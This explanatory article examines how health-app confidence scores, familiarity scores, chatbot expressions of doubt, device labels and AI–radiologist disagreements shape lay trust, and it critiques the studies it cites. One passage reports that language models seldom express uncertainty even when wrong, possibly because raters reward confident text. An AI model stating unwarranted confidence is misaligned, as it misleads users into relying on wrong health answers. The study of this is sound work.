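Suppose an app labels a mole "harmless" and adds "95%". The number may be a class score, which is the model's own output for that label. A neural network produces a raw number *z* for each possible label, and a formula called softmax turns these into shares that add up to 100%:

share of label *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ))

Raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 become class scores of 67%, 24% and 9%. Other models calculate these scores differently. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) explains that in a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, the score can be the share of trees that predict the label.

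The confidence shares add up to 100% even when none of the labels fits. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of a skin classifier that had to choose among seven kinds of lesion. Given photographs of faces, the classifier labelled every one as a vascular lesion, an abnormality of the blood vessels.

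The 95% may instead be a calibrated probability that the result is right. Many class scores are poorly calibrated, so developers have to test them. They sort results with known answers into groups by score, then compare each group's average score with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

calibration error = Σ (results in group / all results) × |accuracy − average score|

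If 100 results have an average confidence score of 95% and 80 are right, the gap is 15 points. If another 100 have an average score of 65% and 60 are right, the gap is 5 points. The calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 10 points.

Finally, the 95 may be a familiarity score, which measures how closely the user's photo resembles the model's training data. Models often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so a low score is a useful warning. A high score is much less informative, because a typical photo can still show a mole that is hard to judge.

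### What readers take the number to mean

People read different meanings into a confidence score. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of chatbots, some participants took the score as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as a measure of agreement among sources, or as evidence that the AI had already verified its answer. Several switched between these meanings during one interview.

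In health screening, a reader may also take the confidence score as the chance of having the disease. If the score is a calibrated probability, this is right for "melanoma, 95%" but wrong for "harmless, 95%", which means a 5% chance that the mole is not harmless. If the alternative is cancer, that 5% is above the 3% risk at which UK guidelines recommend referral, so a score that looks like a strong all-clear can be a reason to see a doctor.

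A number that gives the actual chance of a disease can also confuse people. *Evaluation of Internet-Based Technology for Supporting Self-Care* describes an online self-test for headache that listed migraine at 96%, a brain tumour at 1.1% and meningitis at 0.1%. Patients couldn't tell whether 0.1% was negligible or a realistic danger, and some results frightened them.

Other people read a probability as a yes or no. In *Knowledge and perceptions of risk for cardiovascular disease*, a study in a low-income South African community, most participants did not know how to interpret their heart-risk scores. Those who did generally thought that a high score meant they would develop the disease and a low score meant they wouldn't. Participants also did not understand the word "risk", which is a more basic problem than the choice of format. *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction* warns of a similar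 reaction to AI risk estimates and says that many users defer to a model's output because it looks mathematically precise.

A reader might also read 95% as a measure of severity and take "eczema, 95%" to mean severe eczema. None of these studies tested for that mistake.

### A score for how familiar the input is

Park and colleagues tested familiarity scores with laypeople. They worried that people using health apps at home would submit badly lit photos, noisy recordings or data from a different kind of sensor. They used three published models, which classified skin lesions from images, lung sounds from recordings and Parkinson's disease from phone motion.

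One of their methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the training data relative to their spread. With a single feature, the squared distance is ((*x* − mean) / standard deviation)². If the training examples have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an input of 16 is three standard deviations from the mean, so its squared distance is 9. The full method uses many features at once, calculates a distance for each label, and takes the smallest. A second method, based on Gram matrices, checks for combinations of features that did not appear in the training data.

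These raw distances would mean nothing to a user, so Park and colleagues converted them to a scale from 0 to 100. They set a cutoff *t* that included 95% of familiar inputs. If *m* is the smallest distance and *d* is the distance of the user's input, the conversion they describe amounts to

score = 100 − 10 × (*d* − *m*) / (*t* − *m*), up to the cutoff

score = 90 − 90 × (*d* − *t*) / (*t* − *m*), beyond the cutoff, with a minimum of 0

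Suppose the smallest distance is 0 and the cutoff is 20. An input at a distance of 10 scores 95, one at 20 scores 90, one at 30 scores 45 and one at 40 scores 0. About 95% of familiar inputs score 90 or more because the researchers built the scale that way. The score looks like a percentage, but it isn't a percentage of anything a patient would care about.

### What the score changed

The researchers recruited 192 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. (The paper reports 155 men and 67 women, which adds up to 222, so 155 may be a typo for 125.) Each person saw 24 simulated results, half with a confidence score and half without. The results were positive or negative, and the inputs were familiar or unfamiliar. The interface showed each model's accuracy as 90%. Participants rated their trust in each result on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely" and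 said whether they would see a doctor.

The explanation of the score was fairly clear. It described the number as the system's confidence in "understanding your input data" and said that 100 meant the system had very likely seen similar data before. But the screen then showed "Malignant" beside "99.7", which a hurried reader could easily take as a 99.7% chance of cancer. The study did not test what participants thought the number meant.

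The table gives the size of the difference between results with and without a score as *r*, which is 0 when there is no difference and larger when the difference is more consistent.

| Results compared | Effect on trust | Effect on decision to see a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 0.393 | 0.178 |
| Familiar inputs (high scores) | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Unfamiliar inputs (low scores) | 0.317 | 0.158 |
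| Positive results | 0.394 | 0.258 |
| Negative results | 0.393 | 0.100 |

All these effects were statistically significant. The score affected trust about twice as much as it affected decisions, and its effects were largest for results from images, which laypeople can inspect more easily than a graph of motion. Park and colleagues conclude that people trusted results more when the score was high and less when it was low.

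The table does not clearly support the second half of that conclusion. If high scores had raised trust and low scores had lowered it, the two changes would have largely cancelled out in the test of all results. Instead, the overall effect (0.393) is almost exactly the average of the two separate effects (0.396), and the same is true for decisions. Either the researchers counted a fall after a low score as a change in the expected direction, or adding a score raised trust in both cases. The paper gives no average ratings that would show which explanation is correct.

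Clinicians may react differently from laypeople. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, low confidence scores significantly reduced clinicians' trust compared with no score (p = 0.023), while high scores did not significantly raise it (p = 0.169). The two effects were fairly similar in size, so this is weak evidence that clinicians respond only to low scores.

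Even if low scores reduce trust, they could lead to harmful decisions. A low familiarity score means that the model may not have been able to use the photo, not that the mole is less likely to be cancer. Someone with a worrying mole who sees "malignant, 20" should take another photo or see a doctor, but might conclude that the danger is small.

After seeing the results for each type of data, participants predicted which of five new examples would get a high score. The overlap between their choices and the correct ones averaged 0.75 for images, 0.66 for audio and 0.64 for motion, where 1 is a perfect match. Park and colleagues treat this as learning. But the study had no comparison group that chose without first seeing scores, so participants may already have known what a usable photo looks like.

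### What a score of 95 leaves out

The user study did not test whether people could tell that a result was wrong when it came with a high confidence score. The paper's accuracy figures suggest that such results would be common.

The lung-sound model was right on 78.5% of familiar recordings. Out of 1,000 such recordings, 215 would get a wrong result and about 950 would score 90 or more. Between 165 and 215 of those high-scoring results would be wrong, depending on how many of the 50 lower-scoring results were also wrong. Results scoring 90 or more are therefore right about 77% to 83% of the time. A reader who takes a score of 95 to mean "95% likely to be right" would expect about one error in 20, but about one in five results scoring 90 or more is wrong.

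The gap is wider when the inputs differ subtly from the training data. The table compares the models' accuracy with how many inputs the two detection methods flagged.

| Inputs | Model's accuracy | Flagged as unfamiliar | Would score 90 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar skin images | 92.1% | about 5% | about 95% |
| Skin images from another collection | 74.0% | 10–26% | 74–90% |
| Photographs of faces | no correct label exists | 95–100% | 0–5% |
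| Familiar lung recordings | 78.5% | about 5% | about 95% |
| Lung recordings from another stethoscope | 2.1% | 42–46% | 54–58% |

On the other skin collection, the classifier got 260 of every 1,000 images wrong, but the detectors flagged only 101 to 259 of every 1,000. If they flagged right and wrong results at the same rate, 193 to 234 of the wrong results would still score 90 or more.

The stethoscope recordings are a more extreme case. Of 1,000 recordings, at least 540 would score 90 or more, but the model would be right on only 21 of the 1,000, so at least 96% of the high-scoring results would be wrong. An accuracy of 2.1% is far worse than guessing among four labels, so the two sets of recordings must have differed systematically, perhaps in equipment or labelling. A user with an unusual device could have the same problem, and the score would often not reveal it.

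The detectors were excellent at recognising faces and everyday objects that didn't belong in a skin app, but poor at recognising ordinary-looking skin images that came from a different source. Home users will submit both kinds of image by mistake, and they are more likely to notice the mistake themselves when the image shows a face or an object.

People are also unlikely to notice on their own that scores are too high. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants recognised that an overconfident AI was overconfident. Participants followed its wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for a well-calibrated AI. Seeing how often an AI is right could correct this, but app users rarely find out whether a result was right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work in which people's acceptance of an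 AI's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on its stated confidence.

### "81% sure" for every patient

*Generative AI in healthcare* (Wang, Legg and colleagues, 2026) compared a confidence score with written reasons and with no explanation in a study of 98 people in the UK. The researchers, led from Bournemouth University, wrote 12 short exchanges in which a patient consulted ChatGPT. ChatGPT made a diagnosis in half of them and commented on a doctor's diagnosis in the other half. Participants imagined being the patient and rated their trust from 1 to 5.

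| What ChatGPT added | Trust when it made the diagnosis | Trust when it commented on a doctor's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.85 | 2.75 |
| "81% sure" | 2.85 | 2.89 |
| Reasons | 2.66 | 3.14 |

When ChatGPT made the diagnosis, showing a confidence score made no difference to trust, and people were slightly less willing to use ChatGPT with a score than with no explanation (2.80 compared with 2.94, p = 0.023). Explaining the reasons for a diagnosis lowered trust when ChatGPT made it but raised trust when a doctor had already made it. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers should match the explanation to the AI's role.

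However, the study tied each format to particular conditions. When ChatGPT made the diagnosis, it gave reasons for diabetes and pregnancy, a confidence score for COVID-19 and an infected cut, and no explanation for chickenpox and eczema. People may accept a diagnosis of chickenpox more readily than one of diabetes, whatever the explanation. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to rotate the formats across the conditions.

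Wang and colleagues took the 81% score from a study of ChatGPT's accuracy on a medical examination and used it in every exchange that showed a score. It described the system's overall accuracy and contained no information about the patient, but it was worded as certainty about one person. Since the score never changed and the study did not compare correct and incorrect diagnoses, the experiment can't show whether a score helps people decide which results to believe. The participants were mostly young women, with an average age of 25.

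### When a chatbot expresses doubt in words

Chatbots can indicate uncertainty in the wording of their answers. They can use many different phrases, often not based on a measured probability, whereas OralCam's "likely" was a fixed label for a range of scores.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and attributed to a fictional search engine. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only plain answers. Two others saw doubt expressed in half of the answers, one in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Everyone could check links or search the web.

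| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Some answers with general doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Some answers with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it significantly less and were significantly more accurate than when it expressed no doubt. Doubt phrased in general terms had smaller effects that were not significant. People without AI did best, but this AI was right only half the time, so the study doesn't show that people should avoid better systems.

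Kim and colleagues added doubt to the AI's answers at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Any improvement must have come from people thinking harder or checking other sources. People in the first-person group used a web search for 34% of their final answers when the AI expressed doubt, compared with 23% when it didn't. Yet their accuracy was almost the same with doubt (75.7%) as without it (73.6%), so seeing doubt in some answers may have made them more careful with all of them.

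An exploratory analysis looked separately at cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. In the first-person group, the AI's expressions of doubt lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right (from 92.2% to 89.2%) and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong (from 43.6% to 52.0%). If these effects stayed constant, adding doubt at random would improve people's overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 74% of the time (8.4 / 11.4). For general doubt, the break-even point would be about 57%.

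A chatbot should therefore express doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it is right 80% of the time. The first-person figures imply that expressing doubt about a random half of its answers would lower accuracy by 0.4 points, while expressing doubt about half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones would raise it by 0.6 points. These estimates are imprecise and leave out any general increase in care, but they suggest that even well-placed doubt would prevent only a small share of errors.

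Participants also interpreted the doubt in different ways. Of the 186 people who saw it, 102 thought the particular question was difficult to answer, the interpretation most likely to prompt a check. A few thought the system was trying to seem human or its makers wanted to avoid liability. People who read "I'm not sure" as a legal formality have little reason to check the answer.

Chatbots do not reliably express doubt when they should. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models seldom expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When prompted to state their confidence, the models got an average of 47% of their confident answers wrong. One reason may be that the people whose ratings are used to train such models prefer text without uncertainty. The models tested are old by now, but newer ones could have the same incentive.

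Small differences in wording can change how often people rely on an answer. In the experiments in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% and "I'm fairly sure it's" 68%. They also relied on "I would answer it's" 68% of the time, although it doesn't state any degree of certainty. The paper therefore suggests that people treat an answer with no stated certainty as a fairly confident one. If so, people would rely on a chatbot that leaves out its doubts about as much as on one that says it is fairly sure.

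### The AI's confidence can become the user's own

A score can also change how sure people are of their own judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 Americans predicted from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again, and stated their confidence in each. The AI was well calibrated, with 80% accuracy and average confidence of 80.4%.

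Participants' average confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it and stayed closer to it afterwards, but they did not become more accurate. Immediate feedback on whether they had been right weakened this shift in confidence. When the AI acted as an adviser, participants' average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 percentage points before they saw its advice and by 3.0 points in their final decisions.

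During the AI stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so raising their confidence towards the AI's made their calibration worse. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time but feels 74% sure is overconfident by 10 points. If the AI's score of 80% raises their confidence to 78%, the gap grows to 14 points. This can happen even when the AI is well calibrated, because its score reflects its own accuracy, which is higher than theirs.

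Before working with the AI, more confident participants were slightly more accurate (*r* = 0.172). This correlation was no longer significant during or after the AI stage, although Li and colleagues did not test whether the drop in correlation was significant. Among people who used the AI as an adviser, those with worse calibration rejected its correct advice more often and accepted its wrong advice less often. Overall, their final decisions were less accurate.

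*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's stated certainty was high, by an average of about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. Their confidence differed by only about 0.14 points between correct and incorrect AI advice, so it followed the AI's stated certainty somewhat more closely than its correctness.

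Little is at stake in guessing incomes, and Li and colleagues caution that results might differ for medical images. If the effect carries over to health screening, someone who has spent months using a skin app that shows high confidence scores could become too sure of their own judgment of a new mole and not check it.

### Showing doubt or withholding the result

An app can also withhold a doubtful result. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises against showing low-confidence results when designers know that confidence corresponds to quality. The case for withholding is that people may misread a score, ignore it or remember only the diagnosis beside it.

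Withholding a result makes most sense when the input is unusable. If someone submits a photo of a face to a mole classifier, "vascular lesion" is an unhelpful answer whatever confidence score appears with it. Park and colleagues suggest excluding such inputs, and their detectors could reject at least 95% of the face photos while rejecting about 5% of familiar images. Having a good photo rejected is usually a small inconvenience, since the user can take another.

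The same filter would do much less to reduce ordinary errors. Withholding every familiar lung result with a score below 90 would raise the model's accuracy from 78.5% to 82.6% at best. The filter could also exclude some people unfairly. Park and colleagues note that a detector may reject good photos of dark skin if its training data contained mostly pale skin. Taking a new photo would not fix this, so the people affected would repeatedly get no result.

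Withholding a real but uncertain warning is riskier. OralCam's poorly named "likely" band included about an eighth of the photos that showed a condition. People may also assume that no warning means they are healthy, as researchers fear they do when a smartwatch sends no alert. An app that withholds a result should therefore show a message that it could not assess the mole and that this does not mean the mole is healthy.

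The best choice also depends on whether the result is reassuring or worrying. Replacing a doubtful "harmless" with "the app can't tell, so have this checked" may lead to an unnecessary appointment, while hiding a doubtful "melanoma" may delay cancer treatment. An app should therefore require more certainty before it reassures someone than before it advises a check-up.

Such messages follow another recommendation in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, to express confidence as a suggested action where possible. Users don't have to interpret a percentage, but developers take on more responsibility for choosing the thresholds. The messages could also produce so many referrals that people stop taking them seriously. Microsoft warns in its design guidance that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and advises developers to test them with a system's actual users. For a screening app,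 that test would have to include wrong results with high scores, because neither a score nor a threshold will catch those errors.

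## Telling people how accurate the system is and why it errs

A confidence score applies to one result, but an app can also give users information about its general performance, such as that it detects 90% of melanomas or often fails on blurred photos. An overall accuracy figure can help people decide how much weight to give the app compared with their own judgment, but it can't help them pick out the wrong results because it is the same for every result. Laypeople in the mole experiment were right about 70% of the time on their own. An AI that was right 85% of the time deserved more weight than their first impression, and one that was right 60% of the time would have deserved less.

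### Stated accuracy compared with reasons

Zhang, Genc and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of AI Explanations on Human Perceptions of Patient-Facing AI-Powered Healthcare Systems*, recruited 3,423 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person decided whether a radiology report described a normal or an abnormal finding, with an AI's prediction to help. The researchers randomly assigned each person an AI that was either good or weak and that explained its predictions either a lot or a little, then asked for their opinions of the tool.

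Telling people how well the AI performed could raise their trust and make its output seem more useful. Explaining the reasons for a single prediction made the tool easier to understand but did not necessarily raise trust. When the AI performed poorly, people trusted it less the more information they were given about it.

That last result is the most informative because it suggests that people took in what the disclosures said. If disclosures reassured people regardless of their content, more disclosure would have raised trust in the weak AI too. By contrast, the simulated MediBot's explanations improved people's opinion of it most while its diagnosis was wrong. One difference is that MediBot's weekly explanations justified its current decision, whereas a performance figure can count against the system.

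However, Zhang and colleagues measured perceptions. A weak AI still gives some right answers, and people who distrust all its answers will reject those too. The study also found that the effect of an explanation could depend on whether the AI was right and whether the participant agreed with it, so participants may have judged individual predictions to some extent. That would be easier with a written report than with a mole, because a layperson can often recognise a phrase such as "no fracture".

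### A label for a heart-monitoring watch

A device label can combine an accuracy figure with other facts, such as who has approved the device. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested which of these facts matter to patients. They showed 340 US patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch and phone app that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. The patients imagined that their own doctor or another healthcare provider had recommended the device.

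The labels varied in eight facts, each with two versions, so 256 different labels were possible. The researchers chose 32 and arranged them in 16 pairs. For each pair, participants chose which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. This method, called a discrete choice experiment, makes people give up one advantage to get another. If they were asked directly what matters to them, they might give the answer that sounds most responsible.

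Suppose device A has regulatory approval but low accuracy, and device B has high accuracy but its label doesn't mention approval. One choice between them reveals little. Over thousands of choices with different combinations of facts, a statistical model can estimate how much each fact contributed. In a common version of the model, every fact has a weight, the value *V* of a label is the sum of its weights, and

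probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(*V*(B) − *V*(A)))

Researchers estimate the weight people give each feature of a device by finding the weights that best fit their choices. If approval has a weight of 0.8 and high accuracy a weight of 0.5, 69% of people would choose an approved device over one that is identical except that its label doesn't mention approval. If the device without the mention of approval were the only one with high accuracy, 57% would still choose the approved device.

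Zhu and colleagues reported how much changing one fact, while keeping the others the same, changed the probability that people would trust or accept a device. Their figures are average changes in percentage points.

| Fact on the label | Versions compared | Effect on trust | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | Not mentioned → mentioned | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Performance | Low → high | +16.6 | +14.9 |
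| Oversight by a healthcare provider | Not mentioned → mentioned | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Added value over usual care | Not mentioned → mentioned | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Data sharing | Opt-out → opt-in | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Expert endorsement | Not mentioned → mentioned | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| Validation | Internal → external | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Safety checks | Reactive → proactive | +0.1 | +0.7 |

All the effects were statistically significant except those of safety checks. Most of the confidence intervals for the top four facts overlap, so their order is uncertain. The size of the performance effect depends on how far apart the high and low figures were.

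For three of the top four facts, the labels either gave favorable information or left the fact out. No label said that a device lacked approval or that no provider would check its results. The experiment therefore shows that favorable information on these points raises trust compared with no information, but not how people would respond to unfavorable information.

Every label gave performance figures, and people preferred the labels with better ones, which is the clearest sign that they responded to content. They responded much less to validation, meaning how the device was tested. Validation is external if it uses data from outside the device's development. This can matter a great deal to a user, because a high accuracy figure from internal tests may not apply to their own phone and skin. For example, the skin classifier that Park and colleagues used was much less accurate on images from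 another collection.

Zhu and colleagues suspect that participants relied on mental shortcuts for the more technical facts. Participants may have taken phrases such as "device will be audited" as a sign that basic protections were in place, whichever version they saw. The doctor's imagined recommendation could have added to this impression.

The effects of performance and provider oversight also varied between people. High performance raised acceptance by 21.4 points among people with high health literacy (the ability to read and use health information) but by only 7.7 points among those with low health literacy. An accuracy figure may therefore raise acceptance least among the people who find medical information hardest to use. These people were probably underrepresented, since 78% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Provider oversight raised acceptance by 30.1 points among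 people aged 55 and over, compared with 13 to 14 points in the younger groups.

### How patients rated the labels

In a second experiment, the same participants each rated four labels, one at a time. They agreed that the label was easy to read in 87% of ratings and easy to understand in 84%, but found it too mentally demanding in 27%. They said they would trust the device's results in 71% of ratings, would probably use the device in 72%, and would still seek a second opinion in 63%.

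Zhu and colleagues conclude that people's preferences were not due to a lack of understanding. But they asked only whether the labels were easy to understand, and the QCancer experiment showed that such ratings can differ greatly from tested understanding. For example, the labels gave the watch's accuracy for people who have atrial fibrillation and for people who don't, figures that seem clear but are easy to misread.

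If sensitivity and specificity are both 95% and 2% of wearers have the condition, only 28% of alerts are correct (the positive predictive value). A wearer who sees the 95% figures would probably expect nearly all alerts to be correct. A label could prevent this mistake by stating that about 3 in 10 alerts are correct, but that figure applies only to groups in which about 2% of people have the condition.

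Some facts on the label also made people less inclined to seek a second opinion. Mentioning regulatory approval lowered the odds of stronger agreement with seeking one by 37%, and mentioning provider oversight lowered them by 25%. Mentioning high performance lowered them by 20%, which was not statistically significant. These figures may understate the full effects, because the analysis held constant how credible people found the label, and mentioning approval or oversight had made it more credible.

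A second opinion is less necessary if a provider really does check each result, but approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a weaker reason to skip one. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most through a process that requires a device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The comparison includes performance testing, so authorisation is a sensible reason to prefer one device to another, but an authorised device can still be wrong about a particular wearer. The FDA funded the label study but had no role in its design or analysis.

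### Explaining why screening makes mistakes

Poluektova, Robertson and colleagues tested materials that explain how testing is done and why false results occur (*Designing Information Materials to Reduce Blame and Build Trust in Health Screening*, 2025). Their study covered cervical screening in Ireland and did not involve AI. Screening booklets there usually give the chance of a false result without explaining how one can happen.

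The researchers, from Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, randomly assigned 800 women who were eligible for screening to four groups. One saw only the standard information. The others also saw:

- a "journey map" of the steps from taking the test to getting the result
- the map and a video of a medical scientist describing how laboratories test samples
- the map, the video and a diagram of the testing pathway.

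All the women then read fictional stories about women who developed cervical cancer after screening. They rated how much various people and organisations were to blame, and how much they trusted screening.

The video helped women better understand how far anyone can control false results. They blamed laboratories less, trusted screening results more and saw scientists as warmer and more competent. The map and the diagram worsened this understanding, and women who saw them became angrier, blamed others more for missed cancers and trusted results less. Poluektova and colleagues suggest that technical diagrams can make errors look more preventable than they are.

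The fall in blame is reasonable if women had wrongly assumed that every missed cancer was someone's mistake. The rise in trust is harder to justify. A test that misses 10% of cases misses 10% whether or not anyone could have prevented the errors, so learning that they are unavoidable is no reason to believe a result more. Higher trust would be a correction if some women had overestimated how often errors happen, but the video could also have raised trust because the scientist was likeable. To separate the effect of her manner from the effect of the explanation, the researchers would have needed a group that read the same explanation as text.

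The groups also built on one another, so nobody saw the video without the map, and the video's separate effect is unknown. Ireland's National Screening Service funded the work and has an obvious interest in reducing blame. The setting may also matter. *Trust in cervical screening and attributions of blame for interval cancers* (2024) examined Irish women's trust after a national controversy over an audit of the screening programme. Women who remember the controversy may react more strongly to a discussion of missed cancers.

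Explaining why a system errs is more useful when people can recognise the cause in their own case. Nobody can tell from a screening letter that a laboratory missed something on their slide, but the user of a skin app can see that a photo is blurred. Suppose an app is right on 90% of clear photos and 60% of blurred ones, and 80% of photos are clear. Its overall accuracy is 84%. People who know only that figure will treat all results alike. If they also know the accuracy for clear and blurred photos, they can doubt a result from a blurred photo and take a better one.

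### Testing for reassurance

These studies don't show how much of people's trust comes from the content of such facts and how much from the presence of something reassuring. An experiment could separate the two by giving people the same skin app with randomly assigned statements. The table shows what each explanation predicts, compared with no statement.

| Statement about the app | If people respond to the content | If any statement reassures them |
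|---|---|---|
| "Right 95% of the time" | Trust rises | Trust rises |
| "Right 60% of the time" | Trust falls | Trust rises |
| "Carefully tested by our experts" | Trust barely changes | Trust rises |

The researchers would first have to ask what accuracy people expected, because 60% would be good news to someone who had assumed 50%. They could test approval in the same way, with labels that state that a regulator had reviewed the app, state that none had, or don't mention review. Zhang and colleagues' experiment came closest to this design by combining good and weak AI with different amounts of disclosure, and its results suggest that people respond to the content of the disclosure. The label study supports the same conclusion for information about performance, but it can't show whether the conclusion holds for information about approval or oversight.

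Zhu and colleagues used an imaginary watch partly because giving patients different accuracy figures for the same real device would be deceptive. Researchers could avoid the deception by using two systems that differ in accuracy and giving real patients the true figure for each.

Even if people's trust matched the stated accuracy perfectly, they might still follow wrong results as often as right ones. The experiment would therefore need both right and wrong results, and a warning that applies to only some of them, such as "less accurate on blurred photos". If the warning works, people will follow fewer wrong results on blurred photos than they would without the warning, and about as many right results on clear ones. If it only makes them uneasy, they will follow fewer results of every kind.

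### What regulators require

US rules on informing patients are incomplete and differ between states. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that there is no comprehensive federal framework and that 22 states had enacted 33 laws on AI in healthcare by the end of July. She quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, asking whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said. Without an agreed standard, a patient who is told a system's accuracy has little to compare it with.

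Some of the new duties require disclosing only that AI was involved, not how often it is wrong. In Texas, a practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis must tell the patient. The Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use* explains that a second law requires providers to disclose AI use clearly and in plain language by the date of first treatment, except in an emergency. These disclosures would tell many patients something new. In a national survey that Ashoo (2026) describes in *Disclosure Without Control*, 16% of US adults said their healthcare providers had used AI in their care, and 46% didn't know.

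According to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, a new Californian law will require developers of AI that supports clinical decisions to give clinics and hospitals documents on how they evaluated its performance and limitations, starting in January 2027. PHE Screening's *Appendix B*, which sets out principles for English screening leaflets, is closer to what a patient needs. It requires balanced information that includes harms as well as benefits, though it dates from 2018 and isn't about AI.

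In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA recommends that labels for AI devices explain what the output means, how well the device performs overall and in important subgroups, and all its known limitations. For devices that patients use, it recommends that manufacturers also provide material on the device's purpose, risks and limitations at a suitable reading level. Patients count as users if they interpret a result or make decisions based on it. The guidance mentions positive predictive value, the probability that a wearer's alert is correct, only as one example of a performance measure. The recommendations are not binding, and *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described them as a draft in July 2026.

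Existing law requires labels to give adequate directions for safe use, and the FDA has set stricter conditions for some consumer heart monitors. One rule, summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, covers over-the-counter electrocardiogram software, which analyses the heart's electrical activity. Manufacturers must report the algorithm's sensitivity and either its specificity or its positive predictive value. They must also test the software to show that users can interpret the output correctly and know when to seek care. Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature* lists similar conditions for Apple's heart-rhythm alert, including a test of whether people can use it correctly after reading only the label.

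These rules demand more than disclosure because manufacturers must test what users understand. They don't help someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a mole, because the FDA regulates only software that counts as a medical device. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service could find no generative AI device that the FDA had authorised. Manufacturers that must run these tests could include false alerts and missed cases to find out whether users who read the label correctly also know when to doubt the result.

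## When the AI and the radiologist disagree

An AI's overall accuracy doesn't tell a patient what to do when the AI and a radiologist read the same scan differently. Hospitals that use AI in screening also have to decide whether to tell patients about these disagreements. In experiments on lung and breast screening, people reacted most strongly when the AI flagged a possible problem that the doctor had dismissed.

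### One lung scan, two readings

In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (2025), Madanay and two colleagues asked 1,606 US adults to imagine they had just had a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. Unlike the lung-screening summaries described earlier, these results could contain two separate opinions. Participants read the results both as an entry in their health record and as a transcript of a follow-up conversation.

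The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions. In the table, "low risk" means a 7 mm nodule with a 1–2% chance of cancer and advice to repeat the CT scan in six months. "Medium risk" means a 9 mm nodule with a 5–15% chance of cancer and advice to have a more detailed scan (a PET-CT) immediately.

| AI's reading | Radiologist's reading | Agreement with the radiologist's advice (1–6) | Chose the test the radiologist advised | Would recommend the radiologist (1–10) | Rating of the radiologist (1–10) |
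|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low risk | 4.57 | 63.0% | 7.24 | 7.45 |
| Low risk | Low risk | 4.55 | 63.3% | 7.40 | 7.55 |
| Low risk | Medium risk | 4.63 | 64.5% | 7.43 | 7.58 |
| Medium risk | Low risk | 4.01 | 47.9% | 6.47 | 6.82 |

Only the radiologist who advised less testing than the AI lost support, and the loss was significant on every measure (p < 0.001). That radiologist gave the same reading and advice as the one who worked without AI, so the AI's warning must have caused the difference. Radiologists gained nothing when an AI confirmed their reading.

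### People who want more care and people who want less

The researchers also asked whether participants generally lean towards waiting or taking action, and towards doing only what is necessary or everything possible. They classed 650 people as "maximizers", who want more care, and 302 as "minimizers", who want less. The other 654 were in between.

When the radiologist advised more testing than the AI, maximizers rated their agreement with the advice 0.82 points higher than the middle group did, and minimizers rated theirs 0.43 points lower. These opposite reactions partly cancelled out, so the average of 4.63 does not show that some patients objected. When the radiologist advised less testing than the AI, maximizers rated their agreement 0.47 points lower than the middle group did. Minimizers rated theirs only 0.14 points higher, which was not a significant difference, even though they usually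 prefer less testing.

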